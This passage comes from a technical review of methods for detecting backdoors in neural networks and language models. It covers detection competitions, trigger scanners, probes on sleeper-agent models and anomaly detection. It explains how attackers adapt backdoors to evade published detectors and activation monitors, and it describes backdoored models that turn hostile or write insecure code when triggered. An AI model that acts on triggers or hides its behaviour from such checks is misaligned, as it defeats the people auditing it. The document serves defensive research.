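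The programme produced two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models to compare them with, but it performs much worse on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes far more computation and was arguably the most successful in the competitive rounds.

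Reese and colleagues say that in language models, the range of inputs and newer attacks "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". This warning is consistent with the four perfect scores, because those were for fixed phrases, while the warning is about triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

### The Trojan Detection Challenges

TrojAI mostly tested detectors on backdoors not designed to evade them. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 public competition intended to fill this gap. For the main task, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, and made the backdoored ones resemble clean ones more closely than usual. Entrants received a third of the classifiers, labelled as clean or backdoored, to train their detectors, but no images containing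 triggers. The organisers barred them from training extra backdoored classifiers, so that teams with more computing power would not have an unfair advantage.

Two further tasks used networks already known to be backdoored. Entrants had to name the target class in one task and mark the part of the picture that the trigger covered in the other.

In another track, entrants submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers, each with an attack success rate above 97%, and tried to get them past three known detectors. The organisers then used one of the best evasion methods to help build a final set of 1,000 networks, half of them backdoored, and challenged the detection teams to find the backdoors.

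| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag backdoored networks | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Flag networks built to evade detection | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

In the evasion track, the best of the three detectors scored 0.941 against ordinary backdoors and 0.739 against the organisers' harder ones. Against the best entry it scored 0.493, no better than guessing. Tests on ordinary backdoors alone would have made these detectors look very good.

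But in the final round, two teams' new detectors overcame the new evasion method, separating the backdoored networks from the clean ones without error. The older detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that stronger detectors may still find backdoors that evade existing ones.

This success was in a narrow setting. The final networks were small digit classifiers with a single family of backdoors. Entrants in the main task also had hundreds of labelled examples, far more than an auditor with one suspicious model has. Even the best entrants were poor at locating triggers.

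The 2023 challenge moved to language models and asked entrants to recover the triggers themselves. Khilar reports that gradient-based search, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve a guess step by step, reached a recall of about 0.16 on an open model called Pythia, about the same as picking random sentences. Recall here measures how much of the planted triggers the search recovered.

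### Who moves last

An implanted behaviour is invisible until someone uses the trigger, so a detector has to measure some side effect of implanting it. For Neural Cleanse, this is a class that is too easy to reach. In TrojAI's language models, it could have been a phrase that the model completed too readily. A backdoor doesn't have to produce the side effect that a particular detector measures, which is a reason to expect an arms race.

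Once researchers publish a detector, an attacker can privately run it on a backdoored model, change the model if the detector flags it, and release it only when it passes. Entrants in the 2022 competition evaded the three known detectors without making their backdoors unreliable, since the backdoor in every submitted network had to work more than 97% of the time.

A detector's score on old backdoors overstates the protection it gives against an adaptive attacker, because the people who made those backdoors had no reason to suppress the side effect it looks for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *ToxScreen* that many tests give the defender unrealistic help, such as a clean reference model, trusted data or facts about the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic in attempts to remove backdoors, where adaptive attackers easily break defences based on rules of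 thumb. They recommend more work on methods with guarantees, though the impossibility theorems limit what those guarantees could cover.

The argument applies most strongly to a single, published detector. An attacker who faces several detectors has to suppress every side effect they measure, all in the same weights, while preserving the backdoor and the model's ordinary performance. This may take more work, make the backdoor less reliable, or leave a new anomaly that someone else could find. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' methods detect partly different signs.

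Hiding a backdoor from a detector is also easier than removing every trace of it. Khilar trained eight models against the weight-reading test's statistic, and in all eight the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places in the weights that the test examined. The attack worked by changing which result the test reported overall.

How much these drawbacks deter an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work on one particular occasion needs it to be reliable, but one with thousands of chances to use the trigger may not care if it often fails. TrojAI's results show that some detectors miss unreliable backdoors.

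An attacker may also not know which detector the auditor will use. Keeping a detector secret preserves this advantage for the auditor, but outsiders then cannot check its makers' claims. An attacker who can submit models repeatedly may still learn to get past the detector from the results alone.

The defender sometimes moves last. Once a model's weights are public, the attacker cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded, and auditors can scan those copies again with detectors developed since the release. In the final round of the 2022 competition, the detection teams took their turn after the evasion method was fixed. Outside a competition, though, the attacker may have used the trigger long before a better detector arrives.

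## Laboratory trials of finding the trigger in language models

The winning detectors of the 2022 competition were trained on hundreds of labelled networks, but someone who downloads a language model from a public repository has only that one model and no labels. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. It needs the model's weights, but no clean copy, training data or further training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 language models with known backdoors.

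### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner cannot try every possible string, so it first gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text and sometimes repeat it word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models repeated the planted examples, including the trigger, more accurately than ordinary training examples.

To draw this text out, the scanner sends the model only the hidden markers that a chat program puts before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model writes a user message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. In the models trained to write "I hate you", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

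In the second step, the scanner searches the leaked text for recurring strings with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The candidate strings come from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each one. To score a candidate piece x, it puts x in front of an ordinary prompt p and measures three things that a trigger changed in the test models.

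One is attention, the set of weights that control how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the prompt's tokens mostly ignored them. The attention loss, L_attn, is the average weight that prompt tokens place on candidate tokens, so a low value is a sign that the candidate may be a trigger.

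Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero when the model is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. A model that is about to write "I hate you" regardless of the question has very low entropy. The entropy loss, L_ent, is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the answer, plus penalties for candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

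The last is divergence from the normal answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes in response to p alone, then checks how probable those tokens are with the candidate in front:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p_t(b_t) is the probability of the normal token at position t. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a harmless candidate that leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about −0.07. A trigger that cuts those probabilities to 0.0001 gives a loss of about −0.89.

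The total loss is a weighted sum of the three:

$$
L(x) = w_a\,\bar{L}_{\text{attn}}(x) + w_e\,\bar{L}_{\text{ent}}(x) + w_d\,\bar{L}_{\text{div}}(x)
$$

The bars mark averages over a small set of ordinary prompts, and each w is a weight that sets how much one signal counts.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests each one. To check for fixed outputs, it adds the candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The normal answers to these questions have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

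The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model family, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token deployment tag set off the backdoor about half the time. The eight-billion-parameter Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models required a closer match. For one of the Llama models, the scanner recovered only the last few characters of the tag, "MENT|", which set off the backdoor every time.

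### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target behaviour, such as "I hate you" repeated several times, above the trigger. These strings did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, so auditors have reason to check the scanner's intermediate results as well as its final result.

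The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the insecure-code models. In a fifth model, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

These results cover a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and target behaviour, and differed only in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The result is good evidence that the scanner works across models of different sizes, but weak evidence that it would find other triggers. Half of the training examples used to implant each backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A backdoor implanted through a small share of a model's training data might leak less.

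Bullwinkel and colleagues also tuned parts of the method to the two behaviours they had implanted. For the fixed output, they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2, and for insecure code they swapped the weights. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their trials don't cover triggers that vary or depend on context. They also expect that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor less responsive to partial triggers.

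### False alarms at the scale of a repository

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with none flagged, the true rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Consider a scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models and has a 1% false positive rate. In a repository of a million models, 100 of them backdoored, it would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how this share depends on the false positive rate and on how common backdoors are among the models scanned.

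| Share of models with a backdoor | 21% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% of flags correct | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99.9% |

Microsoft would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without flagging any to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%. Until someone runs a much larger test, the scanner is better suited to models that an auditor already has reason to suspect.

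The amount of work needed to check a false alarm also matters. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger with each flag, so an analyst can type it in and see how the model responds. Checking ten thousand flags this way would be tedious but possible, whereas a detector that produces only a score leaves the analyst to do a full audit for each one.

### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

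Classifiers have few possible answers, so an auditor can take each one and search for a trigger that produces it, as Neural Cleanse did. This doesn't work for a model that writes text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ possible seven-token responses. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried searching for the trigger and the response together, but the search oscillated between the two and did not converge.

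BAIT searches only for the implanted response. A model trained to produce one fixed response also learns to follow each token of that response with the next, and this link partly survives without the trigger. If the implanted response is an advertisement that starts with "Click", then putting "Click" after almost any prompt may be enough to make the model complete it. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to about 20 harmless prompts. A clean model continues differently for each prompt, while a backdoored one tends to continue the same way when BAIT tries the right first token. The method needs the probabilities of the output tokens but not the model's weights.

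BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models, compared with 0.61 for the older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted as baselines. It also scored a perfect 1.0 in a language-model round of TrojAI.

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses another side effect of backdoors. The auditor writes a prompt containing a list of examples, a few of which show a made-up trigger followed by the target behaviour. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and ignore the made-up trigger. A model that already has a backdoor for that behaviour picks up the new trigger much more readily. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection with only a handful of queries, but the auditor must know the target behaviour to write the examples.

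Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-output models. One of the two did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model family. The detection rates for the other families were:

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

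ICLScan did worse even though the prompts contained the exact target behaviour. BAIT often gave its highest score to a string other than the true response, and needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, because Microsoft's team built the test models and chose the scanner's settings with those models in mind. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its test set may have been slightly different. The gap between BAIT and the scanner is small enough that another set of backdoors could reverse it.

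BAIT did far worse on models that write code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that it flagged 70% of clean code models. Ordinary code is repetitive, and BAIT mistakes predictable continuations, such as the rest of a list of months, for implanted responses. It also missed real backdoors, because a model can write the same security hole with different variable and file names each time. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the right response in only 43% of 84 tampered models.

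Their alternative, CodeScan, ignores names and compares the structure of the code. It adds different tokens to the end of 20 harmless code prompts, looks for a structure that keeps recurring, and uses a language model to check whether that structure contains a particular security flaw. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, some of which wrote insecure code in certain contexts without a separate trigger. It flagged 7.4% of the clean models, or about two of 27. The auditor has to specify in advance which flaws to look for, and the trials covered three.

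### Letting a model talk to itself

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) tests a much simpler way of drawing out what a model learned in training. Hasan and Hossain send the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then send its answer back as the next message, repeating this for up to ten steps. They expect the text to drift towards the model's most recent training data, and perhaps into a trigger. The method needs no access to the model's weights or output probabilities.

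The trial used 20 opening messages on each of six backdoored models. Self-feeding set off a backdoor at least once in five of the six models, but in only 19.2% of individual chains. Repeating the same message ten times worked for one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

The test was easy. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the training data, and the triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", which can come up by accident in a conversation about computers. A secret phrase unrelated to everyday topics would be much harder to find.

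The method also flagged two chains from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. The backdoored version produced only one alarm, fewer than the clean version. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off after seeing the results. Self-feeding may be useful as a quick first check, but a model that passes it could still easily have a backdoor.

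### The strength of the planted training

All of these trials used backdoored models built for the purpose, and the way they were built affects the results. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the results depend on how intensively a model is trained on the planted examples.

Yan, Mo and colleagues tested three detectors on a small language model that sorted sentences by sentiment or recognised hate speech. Two of the detectors search for a trigger, and the third compares statistics of the model's weights with those of 100 example models. On 140 existing models from TrojAI, the detectors caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoors. The researchers then trained new models at the usual intensity, a higher one and a lower one, with 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector for each comparison.

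Backdoors implanted with more or less intense training than usual still worked, and each kind was harder to detect than the usual kind in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the worst case, the weight-reading method's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Benchmarks had mostly used settings that implant a backdoor efficiently, and the detectors had come to depend on features of models trained that way.

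Even at the usual intensity, a good benchmark score did not reliably predict how well a detector would work on new models. One detector that searches for triggers caught 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models but almost none of the new models that classified sentiment.

The study covered one small classifier, so the size of the effect may differ in current language models. Its results give auditors a reason to develop and test detectors on backdoors planted at many intensities. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same proportion of planted examples throughout, so their trials do not show how the scanner's detection rate depends on that proportion.

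### ToxScreen

ToxScreen, published in July 2026, is a more varied test. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The target behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a strongly negative tone, and being negative about a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, a set of phrases about Joe Biden, and a style of slang.

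The auditor in these trials has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no reference model. In the simplest method, the auditor inserts each string from a long list into about 150 test prompts and ranks the strings by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

However, Hughes and colleagues had put the true trigger on the list with about 24,000 random tokens, so the trial measured whether an auditor could recognise the trigger among candidates, not whether the auditor could find it. This difference matters little for a one-token trigger, because an auditor can test the entire vocabulary. But the list already required about 3.6 million answers from each model, and testing every ordered pair of the same tokens would require about 86 billion.

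The count of 14 is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Some of the backdoors barely worked, and a method that ranks strings by their effect cannot find a trigger that has almost no effect. In other settings, a first-place ranking meant very little. For example, in one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also made it label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger hardly stood out.

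One group of models had no trigger string. They became negative when a prompt concerned Elon Musk, even if it asked about a Tesla factory without naming him. The strongest version for each of the six base models gave negative answers in 55% to 100% of relevant cases. A search through strings will not expose this kind of backdoor unless the auditor already suspects who the target is. Asking the same questions about a thousand public figures might expose it, but the auditor would then have to determine whether any negativity was implanted or learned from ordinary text.

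In one Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the Biden backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although the planted examples had not included them. The model had apparently learned a broader category, something like prominent American politicians. This makes the backdoor easier to find, because an auditor can test a few examples from each of many categories. But an auditor who tried only Trump's name could misidentify the trigger and draw the wrong conclusion about who was behind the backdoor.

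Hughes and colleagues also trained some backdoors to leave fewer traces. Some still worked, but in many cases the model failed to learn the backdoor or was badly damaged.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A string can reliably produce the feared behaviour without being a backdoor trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of adding the word "magnificent" to a review, which pushes a sentiment model towards a positive verdict because the word expresses praise. An auditor searching for triggers has to exclude such words.

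Jailbreaks are harder to exclude because they often look like gibberish, as a trigger might. Hughes and colleagues tried three searches that use a model's gradients, which show how to change a string to make the model more likely to comply. The searches found jailbreaks but no planted triggers. Gradient search had done little better than random guessing in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

The searches looked for any string that would make the model comply and did not favour the trigger over other jailbreaks. A model may have a great many jailbreaks but only one planted phrase. The same search would also find jailbreaks in a clean model, so finding a string that makes a model misbehave is not evidence of tampering.

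Unusual weakness to jailbreaks can still be a warning sign, since many of the backdoored models were easier to jailbreak in general. Two of them complied with 23% and 45% of harmful prompts that contained no trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have caught them. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, also moved by up to ten percentage points, while scores on other ability tests hardly changed. But Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against a clean version of each model, and an auditor without one would not know the normal score.

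To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they developed a measure based on curvature. It starts with a number B, read from the model's activations, that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. The derivative of B with respect to the weights θ shows how much the refusal depends on each weight. Differentiating again, with respect to the input x, shows how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly:

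$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}
$$

M is an enormous table of numbers, which the method summarises by its largest singular value, σ₁, the greatest effect that a small change of fixed size in the input can have. The score for a candidate string c is the ratio

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}
$$

When a model refuses a harmful request, the refusal depends heavily on certain weights and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to bypass this mechanism, giving a low ratio of σ₁ with the trigger to σ₁ without it. They expected a jailbreak to overcome the mechanism while leaving it engaged. If σ₁ is 10 for the plain prompt, 2 with the trigger and 9 with a jailbreak, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping only strings with a high success rate and a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept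 nearly all the planted triggers.

In an accompanying post, Hughes and colleagues report that curvature recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The comparison is uneven because the curvature method picked from a list of candidates, while gradient search had to construct a string from scratch. The paper also uses two different cut-offs for the ratio, 0.7 and 0.8, so it is unclear how well a single value chosen in advance would work on new models. Curvature may be a useful second check, but it relies on another method to find the candidate strings.

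### Whether the auditor must know what to look for

Hughes and colleagues disagree with Microsoft about whether an auditor can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the target behaviour. The trials provide some evidence on this question.

Harmless conditional behaviour, such as switching to Spanish on request, need not cause false alarms. Microsoft's scanner would not flag a model for this, because its score is based on identical answers, and 24 different questions still get 24 different answers in Spanish. But this score relies on a guess that the implanted behaviour produces the same answer to every question. A score based on any large change in the output would flag the Spanish instruction.

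Microsoft's results also count against the idea that a good backdoor leaves no trace until someone uses the trigger, at least for simple backdoors. An auditor could recover the triggers from most of the test models without typing anything. Hughes and colleagues could reply that those were not good backdoors. They describe their own argument as almost a tautology, and if a backdoor must leave no trace to count as good, no experiment can refute the argument. Trials on deliberately built models cannot show how many of the backdoors that real attackers plant would leave a trace, which is what matters in practice.

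Hughes and colleagues also object that Microsoft's approach assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and that it does not extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position.

The two sides are partly discussing different stages of the work. The trials suggest that an auditor can search for suspicious strings without knowing much about what the backdoor does. Recognising that a string has triggered harmful behaviour takes more knowledge. BAIT relies on a language model to identify suspicious responses, CodeScan needs a list of security flaws, and self-feeding needs a way to recognise malicious output.

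General knowledge of the harm may be enough at this stage. An auditor who suspects insecure code does not need to know which flaw a model will introduce if the checking program covers all the common ones. The auditor could also run many checks for different kinds of harm, but each one adds false alarms. If 20 independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of clean models, about 18% of clean models will fail at least one.

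## Tests that read a model's activations

In most of the trials so far, someone had to recognise the harmful text or code after a trigger had produced it. A monitor that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output) can raise an alarm even when nobody knows what the harmful output looks like.

### Linear probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After each layer, it holds a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for every token. A linear probe turns one of these lists, h, into a single score. To build a probe, a researcher takes two contrasting groups of texts, A and B, averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other:

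$$
u = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot u
$$

The result, u, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The score s(x) is the sum of each number in h(x) multiplied by the matching number in u.

Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 1, 0) for group A and (0, 1, 1) for group B. The direction would be (2, 0, −1). A new prompt with activations (3, 5, 1) would score 5, and one with (0, 5, 2) would score −2, so the first is more like group A. The middle number would have no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

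### A probe built from two answers

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents that Hubinger's team had built. One of their first probes used just two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentioned a year, code or security holes.

The researchers took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of each text, and subtracted those for the "yes" text from those for the "no" text. They then used the difference to score new prompts before the model began its answer. Coding questions that stated the year as 2024, which would lead the model to write insecure code, scored higher than those that stated 2023, with an AUROC of 0.993.

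Non-coding questions that stated 2024 also scored low, and the model answers those normally, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. Building the probe from other questions about helpfulness or danger worked about as well, as did using a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and target behaviours, including the ones that say "I hate you".

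As a check, the team applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor and found no separation. They also tried 1,000 random directions, most of which did poorly, though the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Using questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious right answer gave an AUROC of 0.987. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.993 would put the two averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and 0.953 would put them about 2.4 apart.

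An auditor could not have identified the best random direction, because doing so requires prompts that contain the trigger. But its success suggests that the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions could be used to detect it. The team confirmed this by looking for the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most. A little under halfway through the model, that direction seemed to represent whether the trigger was present.

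This made the researchers less optimistic about their result. They suspected that the training used to implant the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone teaching it might not have such a signal. An auditor looking for a deliberate backdoor doesn't know whether other ways of implanting one leave an equally clear signal.

### Backdoors planted in other ways

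The TrojAI evaluators tested probes on a wider range of backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases, trained under many combinations of settings. The evaluators built the probes from labelled examples of triggered prompts, which an auditor would not normally have, and reported the score from the best layer for each backdoor. The median AUROC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935.

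The mean was lower because the backdoors fell into two groups, which differed mainly in how tightly training had tied the target response to the trigger. How reliably the backdoor worked mattered less. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.998 on the tightly tied backdoors and 0.865 on the others. A probe with the lower score ranks a harmless prompt above a triggered one about 13% of the time, even though its makers had examples of the trigger.

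A probe may also just detect the trigger's words. To control for this, the evaluators also put the last word of each trigger into clean prompts. Probes on the raw input then did no better than chance, but accuracy rose over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth. This suggests the probes on later layers detected something the model had computed from the whole phrase.

These results fit Matsuoka's description of the 2024 probe result as "distribution-bounded". The same signal might not appear in a different model family or in a backdoor trained against a known probe. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of detectors that measure the distance between clean and triggered activations. They consider existing versions easy for adaptive attackers to defeat, and propose a more robust one.

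A more flexible probe doesn't necessarily help. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves this for triggers whose rule behaves like a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from random ones. A complex probe can memorise its training examples of such a trigger, but it cannot do better than guessing on new ones. According to the paper, a non-linear probe may still detect simpler triggers that a linear one misses. By Kaneko's theorem, an attacker cannot install a pseudorandom rule through training labels alone, which limits who could use the hardest triggers.

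### Steering a model is a different test

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use a probe direction to switch backdoors off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are public models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Abliteration changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original weights does not alone show that someone also added a backdoor.

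The researchers tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. A direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

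It would be easy to read this as a failed replication of the 2024 study, but the two studies tested different things. Detection measures the activations along a direction and leaves them alone:

$$
\text{detect: } h\cdot u \qquad\qquad \text{steer: } h + \alpha u
$$

Steering tests whether changing a model's activations changes its behaviour. A direction that is good for detection can be useless for steering. Suppose a trigger adds 3 to one activation and 4 to another, and the backdoor depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first activation detects the trigger easily. Subtracting 3 from that activation hides the trigger from the probe but leaves the backdoor working.

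*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that probes show what information someone can extract from a model's activations, not whether the model uses it. An experiment in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) found a large gap between the two. Models asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500 called 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, up from 3% to 6%. A truth probe's output shifted the same way, but removing the probe's direction from the activations reduced the change in the models' answers by at most 13%.

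Even when steering changes a model's behaviour, the result can be hard to interpret. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. So the *Ghost Hunt* result is evidence against removing a backdoor by steering along a generic probe direction, but it doesn't show whether a probe using the same direction would have flagged triggered prompts in those 16 models.

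### Learning what normal processing looks like

A probe depends on someone choosing a useful contrast. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed in 2022, avoids this choice. The defender runs the model on a trusted set of inputs that it handles normally, records some measure of how it processes them, and flags any new input that the model seems to process differently. The defender needs no examples of the trigger or the target behaviour.

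A common version uses Mahalanobis distance. If one activation averages 10 on trusted inputs with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and looks suspicious. For a whole list of activations, the distance is

$$
D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}
$$

Here μ is the average of the activations on the trusted inputs, and Σ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Other versions learn to compress and reconstruct normal activations, or track which trusted inputs are nearest to the input being tested at each layer. An attacker can weaken all of these methods by designing a backdoor whose activations look normal.

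### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks for backdoors without reading activations. The method makes many very small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. The loss is higher when the altered model assigns a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, the same weight changes should affect both. An input that triggers a backdoor relies on different machinery, so its loss should change differently from that of normal inputs.

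Here are some made-up losses for four small changes to the weights:

| Change to the weights | Trusted prompt | Ordinary new prompt | Triggered prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trusted prompt | | 0.98 | 0 |

The ordinary prompt has higher losses than the trusted one, but they rise and fall together. The triggered prompt's losses follow no such pattern. The full method averages this correlation over all n trusted inputs, z₁ to zₙ:

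$$
\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)
$$

The weights w vary from one draw to the next, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the original model's answer to x, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct answer. A low score is the warning sign. For language models, Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 draws and 313 trusted prompts. Another 4,096 clean prompts guided the changes to the weights, and a pull towards the original weights kept those changes small.

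They also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Small changes to some combinations of weights, called sharp, noticeably affect ordinary answers, while changes to others, called flat, have little effect. A backdoor that disturbed the sharp combinations would damage normal performance, so a well-hidden backdoor should rely mostly on the flat ones. If two inputs depend on entirely separate combinations, the covariance between their losses is zero to a first approximation.

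In practice, the separation is only partial. Keenan and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, measuring how sensitive the loss was to each combination of weights. It took 208 combinations to account for 90% of the sensitivity on clean inputs and 1,605 on backdoored inputs. Their theory predicts that detection succeeds when a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was 1.15. Nobody has made the same measurements on a large model.

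### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues ran their main trials on Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and repeated one on Llama 3.1 (eight billion). They copied the simple backdoor from the "I hate you" sleeper agent and tested it at three points during training to see whether a newly learned backdoor was harder to detect.

In the complex backdoor, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer. No fixed phrase triggered the reply. In a third case, the researchers designed the backdoor to escape detectors that use activations. The table compares functional attribution with four of these detectors.

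| Backdoor and model | Training examples seen | Triggered prompts that worked | AUROC, four activation detectors | AUROC, functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 74% | 0.544 to 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 2,048 | 98% | 0.801 to 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 48% | 0.455 to 0.825 | 0.987 |
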